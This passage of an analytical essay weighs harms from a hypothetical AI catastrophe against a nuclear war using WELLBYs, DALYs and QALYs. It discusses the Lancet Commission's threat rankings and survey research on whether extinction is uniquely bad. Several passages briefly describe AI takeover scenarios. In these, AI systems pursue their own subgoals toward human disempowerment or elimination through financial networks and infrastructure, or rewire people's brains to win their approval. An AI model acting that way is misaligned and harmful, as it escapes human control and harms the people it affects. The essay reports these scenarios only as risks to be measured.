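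There are principled objections to setting the neutral point at either 0 or 5. At 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report less than 0. At 5, keeping someone alive at 4 makes things worse, and a great many people rate their lives below 5. Even a neutral point of 2 has implications that are hard to accept. Our World in Data reports that two-thirds of Afghans in one survey rated their lives at 0 or 1, so saving any of them would count as harm, though most would presumably want to be saved.

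Part of the disagreement is about what wellbeing is. If it consists of feeling happy, then 5 on a happiness scale, where a person is neither happy nor unhappy, is a natural neutral point. Dupret and Plant suggest that if wellbeing consists of how people judge their own lives, people may get to choose their own neutral points. They recommend showing how results change as the neutral point varies. This is sensible, though the results for large catastrophes change a great deal.

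Outcome A is the war that kills 400 million people, and outcome B is the AI catastrophe that kills all 8.3 billion. Suppose everyone would otherwise have had 40 more years at 5.5, and each survivor of A loses one point for five years. B is then 14 times as bad as A with the neutral point at 0, 12 times as bad at 2, and only 3.5 times as bad at 5. The ratio is so much lower at 5 because the survivors' losses make up most of A's total. With the neutral point at 6.05, the average life is worse than nothing, so killing everybody counts as an improvement. That is a good reason to reject 6.05 for this purpose, but the survey that produced it was larger than four of the others.

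WELLBYs have a clear advantage over DALYs and QALYs for AI catastrophes because they can count a loss of control that leaves people healthy. A comfortable but powerless population might lose nothing in DALYs or QALYs. The Happier Lives Institute cites research in which differences in freedom explained differences in life satisfaction between countries better than income did. If disempowerment lowered everyone's life satisfaction by one point for 40 years, the total loss would be 332 billion WELLBYs, or 29% of the loss from extinction with the neutral point at 2.

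But a satisfaction score can also miss a harm completely. Greenblatt's estimates count people as dead if an AI system rewires their brains to make them approve of it, yet those people might well rate their lives at 10. Someone who thinks a good life needs real achievement or knowledge as well as contentment would want a different measure.

Money could also link the units. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central figure of £13,000 per WELLBY, with a lower bound that matches the official value of a QALY as closely as possible. At £13,000 per WELLBY, Ben's loss is worth £1.8 million. The value of a statistical life, the usual government figure for a death avoided, comes from a different calculation. Pricing all the units makes them easier to add up, but they still give conflicting results for Ben.

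### Does one person's 4 mean the same as another's?

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that a point is the same size for everyone and all along the scale. The Happier Lives Institute cites some evidence for this from a YouGov survey, in which people tended to give the same scores to words for different degrees of good and bad, and from a study that found people use satisfaction scales in a roughly linear way. But it also cites forthcoming work in which people used scales very differently, even for simple questions such as how curved a line is. In a pilot survey described in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023), only 56% of participants said they used the satisfaction scale linearly. Most thought of the ends of the scale as the best and worst lives possible, but a substantial minority based them on their own past.

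That minority would be a problem after a catastrophe. Someone who has lived through a nuclear winter might rate an ordinary hungry day at 6 because it is so much better than last year. If Ben's score rose from 2 to 4, he might have adapted and feel better, which would be a real reduction in harm, or he might feel just as bad and have a new idea of what 2 means.

DALYs and QALYs avoid this difficulty by giving everyone in the same condition the same weight, but that weight still depends on whose opinions are averaged. Under an earlier set of values for England, the people in very bad health averaged 0.313 instead of 0.243, mainly because the two sets treat pain differently. Researchers produce separate values for each country, so anyone counting the harms of a worldwide war would have to choose which country's values to use.

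The argument that WELLBYs rely on real experience is also weaker for these catastrophes than for ordinary policy. Researchers have used people's ratings of their own wellbeing to estimate the effects of conflicts in Bosnia, Ukraine and Syria, but nobody has lived under a hostile superintelligence or through a global famine. Someone would have to guess the survivors' scores, and the institute criticizes DALYs for relying on much the same kind of guess.

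### How much worse is the worst pain?

A scale from 0 to 10 leaves little room for extremes. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the most intense pains and pleasures people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. They call this the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis, where "valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. The alternative is that the range is about tenfold at most, or that experiences beyond it are too rare to matter.

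They tested the idea in a 2019 online survey, which had 97 participants after they removed likely bots. Participants described the most painful and second most painful experiences of their lives, scored both from 0 to 10, and then said how many times worse the first had been. The median answer was two. If each milder experience were half as bad as the one before it, the worst would be more than 100 times as bad as the one seven steps below it. But the median scores for the same two pains were 9.6 and 8.0, which would make the worst only 1.2 times as bad as the second worst. For 86% of participants, the ratio they gave was higher than the ratio between their scores.

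The researchers also simulated people with between 10 and 1,000 memories each. For pleasure, simulations in which a few experiences were far more intense than the rest matched the survey better than those in which intensity followed a bell curve. The researchers suggest that people use most of the scale fairly evenly but squeeze the most extreme experiences into the space between 9 and 10. Some specialists already treat pain this way. A scale for cluster headaches defines 10 as ten times as intense as 5, and on the entomologist Justin Schmidt's index of insect stings, each whole number represents ten times the pain of the one before.

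The survey is decent evidence that scores near the top of the scale bunch together, but weak evidence for a hundredfold range, because nobody knows what people mean when they call one pain five times worse than another. They may exaggerate or be bad at this sort of arithmetic. About a dozen participants scored their second worst pain higher than their worst. The seven equal steps are also extrapolated from a single step at the top. One biological objection is that intense sensations use energy, and making them stronger than necessary had no evolutionary benefit. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the brain may need spare capacity for rare cases when many bad things happen at once, and they call for a larger study.

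If they are right, counting years of suffering can give the wrong ranking, because it treats every month of severe suffering as equal. In the table that opened the comparison, each survivor of A suffered severely for a year and everyone in B for a month, which made A about eleven times as bad by suffering alone. If the suffering in B were twelve times as intense, B would be worse than A, and if it were 100 times as intense, B would be about nine times as bad.

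It would also make the suffering in a slow death count for more. A month at 0 instead of 5.5 is a loss of less than half a WELLBY, compared with the 140 that Ana loses by dying when the neutral point is 2. If the true loss from that month were 100 times as large, it would be 46 WELLBYs, or a third of the loss from the death itself.

### Can many small harms outweigh one terrible one?

All three units assume that harms to different people add up. In DALYs, extensive burns have a short-term weight of 0.314, so a person who has them for a month and then recovers loses 0.026 DALYs. About 1,500 such people together lose as much as Ana. However mild a harm is, if enough people suffer it, the total will exceed the loss from any single tragedy.

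The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this kind of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones, who works in a television station's transmitter room, is trapped under equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has another hour to run, and his injury won't get worse if the station waits until the end. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones immediately, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

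Scanlon's reason is that a moral rule has to be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match. The number of people can still matter when the harms are of similar size, so Scanlon can favour saving five lives over saving one.

A *lexical threshold* is another obstacle to adding harms together. Its supporters believe that some suffering is so bad that no amount of milder suffering can outweigh it, just as no second letter can move a word that begins with B ahead of one that begins with A. The idea is common in suffering-focused ethics, a group of views that put preventing suffering first.

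The main argument against thresholds uses a long series of small steps. It starts with one person in the worst possible pain. Surely it would be worse for two people to have pain 10% milder, and worse still for four people to have pain 10% milder than that. After 44 steps the pain is only about a hundredth as intense. If every step made things worse, the mild pain of the many people at the end is worse than the agony of the one person at the start. A defender of the threshold has to say that at some step the slightly milder pain is not worse, however many people have it. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, who developed arguments of this type in the 1990s, more radically questioned whether the last outcome in such a series must be worse than the first, even if each is worse than the one before.

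The argument is strong, but it doesn't justify the exchange rates in DALYs. Starting from one person, forty-four doublings give about 18 trillion people, roughly 2,000 times the number now alive. Someone could therefore accept every step and still think that no number of mild pains among people now alive could outweigh one person's torture.

Alastair Norcross made a more practical objection in a 1997 paper on headaches and human lives. A lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it is fine to let everyone drive faster for convenience. That seems to trade a few deaths for many small benefits. Similarly, if each of a hundred million viewers had a one in a hundred million chance of ending up in Jones's place, nearly all of them would probably choose to watch the match without interruption. Scanlon's defenders can answer that Jones is already under the equipment, so the risk he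 faces isn't tiny. That distinction is reasonable for a rescue, but policy on nuclear weapons or AI is more like the speed limit, since nobody knows yet who the victims would be.

In 2014, Alex Voorhoeve defended a compromise that adds up smaller harms only if each is serious enough compared with the largest harm at stake. On some versions of this view, many broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. One problem is that adding a third group of people to a choice can change which harms count and reverse the ranking of the first two groups.

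This dispute affects the comparison between A and B. When harm was counted in healthy years, B was about ten times as bad as A, and almost half of A's total came from 7.9 billion survivors losing two years each. Someone who thinks a loss of two healthy years is too small to weigh against a death would leave those losses out, which would raise the ratio from ten back to 21. Even if each survivor lost only a week, a full sum would include 150 million healthy years from those losses, as much as 3.8 million deaths like Ana's.

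## What happens when both threats are counted in healthy years of life?

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health measured nuclear war, AI, obesity, smoking and 13 other threats on one health scale, using disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Its report came out in October 2026, after about three years of work. The Commission's chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME coordinates the Global Burden of Disease study, which also uses DALYs.

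When IHME (2022) announced the project, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections. It did not name AI, but it left room for threats that might emerge. Murray later previewed the findings on a think tank's podcast, and the episode page, CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, listed malicious use of AI as a "wildcard".

The Commission arranged the threats in a pyramid. At the top are the two it thinks could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI. Below them are 15 "major catastrophic" threats, each with a total above 1 billion DALYs. That threshold is about twice the toll of COVID-19, which was roughly 500 million DALYs.

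| What the Commission counted, 2025–2100 | DALYs |
|---|---|
| All disease and injury, baseline forecast | 246 billion |
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change, high emissions compared with low | 1.89 billion |

The first two figures appear in Dockrill (2026), *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, and the climate figure appears in Cribb (2026), *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*. The nuclear and AI figures are less reliable because they come from a self-published Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), whose headline means that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. The commentary also gives a figure of 133 million nuclear deaths. It gets at least one other point about the Commission's report wrong, but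 a check against the underlying forecasts shows that these numbers are about the right size.

### What policy could change

The totals for individual threats are what the Commission calls *amenable* DALYs. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the programme note for the presentation in Berlin, defines them as the gap between a plausible worst future and a plausible best one, added up from 2025 to 2100:

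$$\text{amenable DALYs} = D_{\text{worst}} - D_{\text{best}}$$

If one disease will take away 5 billion healthy years whatever governments do, its amenable total is zero. A second disease that takes away 3 billion under bad policies and 1 billion under good ones has a total of 2 billion, so it ranks higher although it does less harm. The list therefore ranks threats by how much difference policy could make. According to Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026), Kanem called the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive" and said this was why obesity and low educational attainment were on the same list as nuclear war.

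This is a sensible way to advise a health ministry. Without a common unit, officials tend to give less weight to a war that may never happen than to a familiar illness that kills people every day, because nobody has a number for the war. The Commission provides one in a unit that ministries already use. It also leaves out harm that no policy can prevent, which keeps the list useful for setting policy.

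However, the gap doesn't measure the cost of closing it. Moving from the worst obesity future to the best would mean changing how billions of people eat and exercise, while nine governments control all the world's nuclear weapons. A smaller gap might be much cheaper to close, or it might be politically impossible to close. Setting a budget would require an estimate of healthy years saved per dollar.

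The totals also overlap. Dockrill warns against adding them up because the Commission calculated each threat separately, so a person with both obesity and high blood pressure can count under both. The Commission partly avoided this problem for pandemics by listing only natural ones among the 15 and putting pathogens designed with AI under malicious AI. That may leave no category for a pathogen that terrorists engineered without AI.

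### Are the two extinction-level figures weighted by probability?

The figure of 133 million deaths is almost certainly an average over possible futures, most of which have no nuclear war. The Chinese commentary presents it as the number of people a nuclear conflict would kill, but that is far too low for a war that might end in extinction. Even the smallest war in Xia's study leaves 255 million people without food. Cribb reports that the Commission considered outcomes ranging from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors. An average over that range could easily be 133 million, or 1.6% of the people now alive.

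The same reasoning applies to AI. If extinction took 45 healthy years from each of 8.3 billion people, the total would be about 374 billion DALYs, 36 times the reported AI figure. The World Health Summit's note also calls the totals "expected" DALYs.

Anderson traces the probabilities to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Cribb says the forecasters collectively put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, which matches neither the superforecasters' median (0.4%) nor the AI experts' (3%). Cribb may have confused this figure with the tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe.

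The tournament's medians allow a rough check on the reported totals. For nuclear war, with every catastrophe short of extinction at the minimum of 830 million deaths, the experts' medians imply this many expected deaths:

$$(0.08 - 0.0055) \times 830\text{ million} + 0.0055 \times 8.3\text{ billion} \approx 107\text{ million}$$

The reported 133 million is a little above this minimum, as expected, because many nuclear catastrophes would kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

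Dividing 9.35 billion DALYs by 133 million deaths gives 70 healthy years lost per death. That is high, given that the average person alive today is over 30. The long standard lifespan in the Global Burden of Disease study, close to 90 years, must explain part of it. Injury and hunger among survivors presumably account for much of the rest. At 70 years per death, the forecasts imply the following.

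| Threat | Superforecasters' medians, at least | Experts' medians, at least | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conflict | 2.7 billion DALYs | 7.5 billion | 9.35 billion |
| AI | 3.2 billion | 23 billion | 10.4 billion |

The AI total is less than half of what the AI experts' answers imply. Even at 45 years lost per death, their minimum would be 14.6 billion years. The Commission may have given more weight to the superforecasters' forecasts, or some AI risk may remain even in its best future, in which case the gap would not count that risk.

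The result depends heavily on whose forecast is used. If the experts' medians were taken at full value, AI would be level with obesity at the top of the list. If Hubinger is right that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected loss is 58 billion DALYs, two and a half times the figure for obesity. AI's 11% lead over nuclear conflict means very little compared with these differences.

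The comparison with obesity is also flawed, because the obesity figure of 23.1 billion DALYs seems to be the gap between two definite futures, with no discount for how unlikely the worse one is. A nuclear figure calculated the same way would assume that the war happens. If the war killed 80% of humanity, as in Xia's largest scenario, the loss would be around 465 billion DALYs, about 50 times the reported nuclear figure. The Commission could reply that a war on that scale is too improbable to be the "plausible" worst case, and that expected harm is the right measure for something that will probably never happen. That is a fair reason to use expected harm, but the obesity gap should then be discounted for its probability too before the two are ranked.

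The Commission also counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010 as evidence that the danger is real. These incidents show that the probability isn't zero, but they don't help much in judging whether it is 4% or 8% by 2100, a difference that would roughly double the expected harm.

### What counts as malicious AI?

The label suggests people using AI as a weapon, and most press accounts describe the threat that way, but the Commission's report also covers loss of control to AI systems with aims of their own. Cribb quotes a passage in which this is the "final pathway". Such systems might set themselves subgoals that lead to "human disempowerment or elimination", especially if they got into financial networks or important infrastructure. The other pathways Cribb lists are engineered diseases, attacks on government and finance, and AI-generated falsehoods spreading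 through medicine, politics and food supply. The Chinese commentary nonetheless claims that biological weapons are the only route to extinction the Commission considered.

Cribb is also an imperfect guide, since one sentence that Cribb credits to the Commission appears almost word for word in the abstract of *Extinction of the human species*. Still, the passage on loss of control is specific and fits the forecasts, which were about extinction caused by AI in general, so AI systems acting on their own are very probably included. "Malicious" is then a misleading name, since the people who built such a system might have meant no harm.

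Including disempowerment in the description doesn't put it in the total, because the 10.4 billion is a figure for deaths and illness only.

The Commission also excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely before 2100. It excluded mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, because nobody has made any yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. Nobody has made a hostile superintelligence yet either, but the Commission included AI, presumably because forecasters had already given probabilities for it. That is a practical reason, but it means that a threat can be missing from the pyramid simply because nobody has asked forecasters about it.

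### How people read the figures

The Lancet's editorial influenced the tone of much of the coverage. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes a warning that the two dangers "would inflict an apocalypse on humanity", though it adds in the same sentence that their likelihood remains low. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's story, attributes that warning to the editorial.

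Some readers drew conclusions that the numbers don't support. The Chinese commentary used that 11% lead to claim that damage from AI would far exceed damage from nuclear conflict. That claim is defensible on other grounds, since both groups in the tournament thought AI at least five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Cribb credits the Commission with expressing the fear of annihilation "with higher confidence" than before. But the Commission took its extinction probabilities from a tournament that ended four years earlier, so its report gives no reason to be more confident in them than the forecasters were.

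The most serious weakness is the age of those forecasts. Anderson also cites much higher estimates from people in the industry, including Hubinger's and Elon Musk's 20% chance of "annihilation". These are individual guesses about different events, so they can't simply replace the tournament's medians. The Commission recommends a permanent monitor to track the threats, and new AI forecasts would be an obvious thing for it to collect.

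Others reject such probabilities altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers figures like 10% or 20% unscientific because nobody can verify or refute them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero and called Hubinger's estimate irresponsible. Khlaaf and Huang were responding to the warnings from Anthropic, but Khlaaf's objection applies equally to the numbers under the Commission's pyramid. (It applies to Huang's zero as well.)

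The commissioners' claims were modest. At the launch Kanem spoke only of a "non-zero risk" of extinction, and according to Cribb the report calls its conclusion about the probability of the two top threats "tenuous". Ibrahim Abubakar, a commissioner at University College London, said the aim was to help policymakers understand the risks and how to reduce them. Murray stressed that "humanity still has the agency to act". These statements don't make the probabilities testable, but they suggest that the Commission wanted the ranking to start work on prevention. A figure wrong by a factor of three may be good enough for that, but not for choosing between AI, at 10.4 billion, and nuclear war, at 9.35 billion.

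### How many healthy years would extinction cost?

Better forecasts would not resolve another difficulty, which appears when we assume that extinction happens. If 8.3 billion people die and each loses 45 healthy years, the total is 374 billion DALYs. That is only 16 times what obesity policy could avert, and about one and a half times the ordinary burden of disease and injury to 2100.

Using the Commission's own numbers raises the total somewhat. The Commission forecasts that population will peak at 9.5 billion in 2064, and its nuclear figures work out to 70 healthy years lost per death.

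| Assumption | DALYs lost in extinction | Compared with obesity | Compared with all baseline disease and injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion people, 45 years each | 374 billion | 16 times | 1.5 times |
| 8.3 billion people, 70 years each | 581 billion | 25 times | 2.4 times |
| 9.5 billion people, 70 years each | 665 billion | 29 times | 2.7 times |

The last row is probably too high, because the 70 years seem to include harm to survivors, and extinction would leave no survivors. Even so, extinction comes out as less than three times as bad as 75 years of ordinary illness and injury.

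Spread over the 8.3 billion people now alive, the obesity figure is 2.8 healthy years lost per person. Extinction would take 45 from each of them. The ratio of 16 comes from dividing 45 by 2.8, and the calculation includes nothing else about extinction.

Moving the cut-off from 2100 to a later date would, by itself, make extinction look smaller relative to obesity. If obesity kept causing the same loss each year, its total by 2200 would be 54 billion DALYs, while extinction's would still be 374 billion, since everyone can die only once. The ratio would fall from 16 to 7. A later cut-off would raise the ratio only if the count also included the lives of people who would otherwise have been born, and whether to include them is a moral question that can't be answered with DALYs.

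A count of lost health can even treat those missing people as a benefit. Dockrill reports that better education would lower the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, because fewer people would be there to fall ill. That reasoning does little harm in a forecast about schools, but it gives bizarre results for extinction. The baseline of 246 billion DALYs is about 3.3 billion a year. If everyone died at the start of 2027, their deaths would avoid about 240 billion DALYs of expected illness. Subtracting this from 374 billion leaves a net loss of 134 billion, less than six times the obesity figure. The problem arises whenever someone compares total disease in a world with people and a world without them. It doesn't arise if the Commission counted only deaths from the threat itself, which would be sensible.

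Extinction risk can still be large on the Commission's scale. A 6.2% chance of extinction by 2100, at 45 healthy years lost per person, would equal the obesity gap. The AI experts of 2022 gave about half that probability, and Hubinger gives a much higher one. Someone who accepted the higher forecasts could therefore rank AI first even if they cared only about the health of people now alive.

A count of DALYs gives no extra weight to the deaths that would complete human extinction. Killing 99% of humanity would leave 83 million people, about as many as live in Germany. If they died too, the total would rise by 3.7 billion DALYs, less than a sixth of what the Commission thinks better obesity policy could prevent.

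## Do people judge extinction to be far worse than near-extinction?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Moving from peace to the 99% war adds 99 times as many deaths as moving from the 99% war to extinction. Parfit wrote that most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is the greater one, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater".

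The reason was how much human history might still be to come. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

Parfit expected two groups with different values to agree that extinction would be far worse than near-extinction. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret losing all the happiness that future people would have had. Other people care little about that sum but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret losing the highest achievements in these areas, which are probably still to come. But Parfit offered no evidence for his remark about what most people think, and nobody tested it for decades.

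### The experiments

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked a version of the question to 1,251 British people recruited online. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because people like the word "peace", and didn't specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the near-extinction toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible.

Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first or second difference in badness was greater. Schubert and colleagues count someone as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they think the second difference is greater. In the basic version, only 23% did, so Parfit was right that most people see the first difference as greater.

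Four other groups saw altered versions. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with Oxford students and with 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. They recruited those 71 people mostly through an effective altruism newsletter.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
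|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future assured | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version. Counting all these people as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the British figures to 19% for the basic version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the good future, but the pattern remains the same.

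The zebra version tests whether people's answers depend on sympathy for the victims. People presumably feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying person, but may still care about losing the species. The researchers chose zebras because their extinction would hardly affect humans. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras rather than humans. This fits the sympathy explanation, but people may instead be used to thinking about wild animals as species rather than as individuals.

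In the sterilization version, humanity still ends but nobody is killed. The share doubled in Britain, while the smaller rise in America could be due to chance. This version doesn't completely isolate the loss of the future, because it also harms people now alive. If everybody were sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it, whereas if a fifth of people could still have children, there would be some young people around.

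For the reminder, the researchers used the basic version and asked people to consider the long-term consequences. They explained that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived and would have none if nobody did. They also told participants that recovery from an 80% loss was possible, which gave anyone who had assumed that civilization was finished either way a factual reason to change their answer. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, was therefore not quite right to say that the reminder added no real information and only highlighted what participants could have worked out.

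The last version adds that if humanity avoids the catastrophe or recovers from it, people go on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. It also adds that extinction means all human knowledge and culture disappear forever. Schubert admitted in the talk that "we hammered home the extreme difference", and a milder description might have persuaded fewer people.

### How much worse is "uniquely bad"?

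Nobody in these experiments had to say how *much* greater one gap was than the other. The answers still put a limit on the break-even ratio. Let $a$ be how bad it is for 80% of people to die and $b$ how bad extinction is, both compared with no catastrophe. Someone who thinks the gap between no catastrophe and 80% is greater believes that

$$a > b - a, \quad\text{so}\quad b < 2a$$

For most British participants in the basic version, then, extinction is less than twice as bad as the death of 80% of humanity. If a war like Xia's largest killed 80% of people and was at least twice as likely as extinction from AI, anyone who shared this view and compared expected harms would have to rank the war as the greater harm.

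The minority's answers imply that extinction is more than twice as bad as near-extinction, but the ratio could be 3 or 300,000. The experiments confirm Parfit's guess about most people but can't show how many share his own view that the gap between near-extinction and extinction is very much greater than the gap between peace and near-extinction.

### Insensitivity to large numbers

Howdle (2022), in *Nuclear War and Scope Neglect*, suggests that so many people may disagree with Parfit because they can't take in numbers this big. In the standard example of scope neglect, researchers asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

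People seem to do something similar with human lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) ran three studies with American students to test whether the value of saving a fixed number of people depends on how many others are in danger. They called the effect *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with a candle, which makes less difference in a bright room than in a dark one.

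In one study, 54 students imagined they were officials of a small country and compared aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Most students understood that both would save the same number, yet 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, while 14% preferred the larger one.

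In another study, students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. They rated the benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones, and would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59%.

In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. For 65% of them, the answer rose with the number of people the disease killed. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100.

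The evidence has since become less clear. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The water-plane result held up both times. The paired aid programme result reversed in all three attempts, with people preferring to save the smaller proportion. Evidence is also mixed for the related idea that sympathy is strongest for a single victim. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found that compassion may start to decline with the second person in danger. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

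Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also cite an experiment on how large the death tolls of wars seem to people. The perceived size grew roughly as the number of deaths to the power 0.32. Outcome B kills 21 times as many people as outcome A, but on this formula it would seem only 2.6 times as large ($20.75^{0.32} \approx 2.6$). The death of 80% of humanity would seem 93% as large as the death of everyone. However, the distortion almost vanished when the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day rather than per war.

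Numbing may well make near-extinction and extinction feel alike, but it can't be the main reason people disagree with Parfit. Whether they count future people at all matters most. Someone with perfect sensitivity to numbers who counted only the dead would also disagree with him, because the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying is four times the gap between 80% and everyone dying. Someone with severe numbing who did count future people would probably side with Parfit. On the earlier million-year count, extinction would mean the loss of about 16,000 times as many lives as the death of 80% of people now alive. Even after raising that ratio to the power 0.32 to allow for numbing, extinction would seem 22 times as bad, though this stretches the formula far beyond the scale of any real war.

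### How high a priority?

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five studies in the United States and China on how much importance people give to preventing extinction. Between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within about a century would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% said it would be good.

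When the researchers asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. Neglect of future generations can hardly explain such high thresholds on its own, because a 30% chance of extinction means 2.5 billion expected deaths among people now alive.

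Coleman and colleagues tried to change these judgements in two experiments. In one, some participants first considered a risk that everyone in a city of a million people would die, which was meant to make the scale of extinction more obvious. Their median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% among participants who did not consider the city first. In the other, participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, including practice problems. Their threshold was about the same as that of participants without training, but they estimated a lower chance of extinction, 5% instead of 12%.

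Neither experiment changed how people weighed preventing extinction against issues such as healthcare and education. The researchers suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. That may be too strong, because the average answer differed between the experiments. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants on average leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the city experiment (about +0.6) and slightly towards the other issues in the training experiment (about −0.7).

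People could also give extinction risk a low priority and still think extinction is far worse than near-extinction. In one of the samples, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk, but some of them may doubt that anyone knows what would work. Some may also feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now. The surveys are therefore only indirect evidence on Parfit's question.

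### Values or inattention?

Schubert and colleagues think the answers to the basic version partly reflect a failure to think about the future. That version mentions only death tolls, so people compare those. In both countries, a short reminder doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that the original answers weren't settled convictions. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the study, Schubert concludes that these views may be "relatively unstable". People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

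Some of Coleman's results support this. Given a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, people most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, they also thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. This suggests that many people care about the future but don't consider it when comparing two disasters unless something prompts them.

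After what it called a quick skim, The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, interpreted the unprompted answers as evidence that people's gut attitudes are not "particularly extinction averse". It also asked whether the version with the very good future was "a bit like leading the witness". The same concern applies to the reminder, which directed people's attention to the long term but not to the victims. When an audience member at Schubert's talk asked about a version that emphasized suffering, Schubert said the team hadn't considered one. Without such a version, nobody can tell whether people moved towards their real views or just towards whatever the researchers had mentioned last.

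Many people also kept their original view despite the prompts. After the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. Howdle writes that most people agree with Parfit once reminded, but only a bare majority did in Britain (97 out of 193) and a minority did in America. Even with a wonderful future guaranteed, about a quarter of the British and a third of the Americans still disagreed with him. Some may not have read carefully, but inattention to the future is a poor explanation for the rest. They may care about people who exist and not about creating more of them. When the researchers asked 183 Americans in a preliminary survey whether an extra happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

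People's factual beliefs complicate both interpretations. Someone who cared deeply about future people could still choose the gap between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, because they expected the survivors never to recover or the future to be miserable. In the same preliminary survey, people who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a fairly strong correlation of 0.51). Schubert suspects that pessimism is a major reason why people don't consider extinction more important, and finds this encouraging because facts might change their minds. But the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, or slightly better, so pessimism probably explains only some of the answers.

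The reminder version is the closest to the real choice, because people making policy on nuclear weapons or AI should consider the long term but can't count on a perfect future. In that version, 50% of British respondents and 39% of American respondents found extinction uniquely bad. Those figures are a better guide to public values than the 23% or the 77%, although they come from online samples that may not represent either country, and the British sample was only 35% female.

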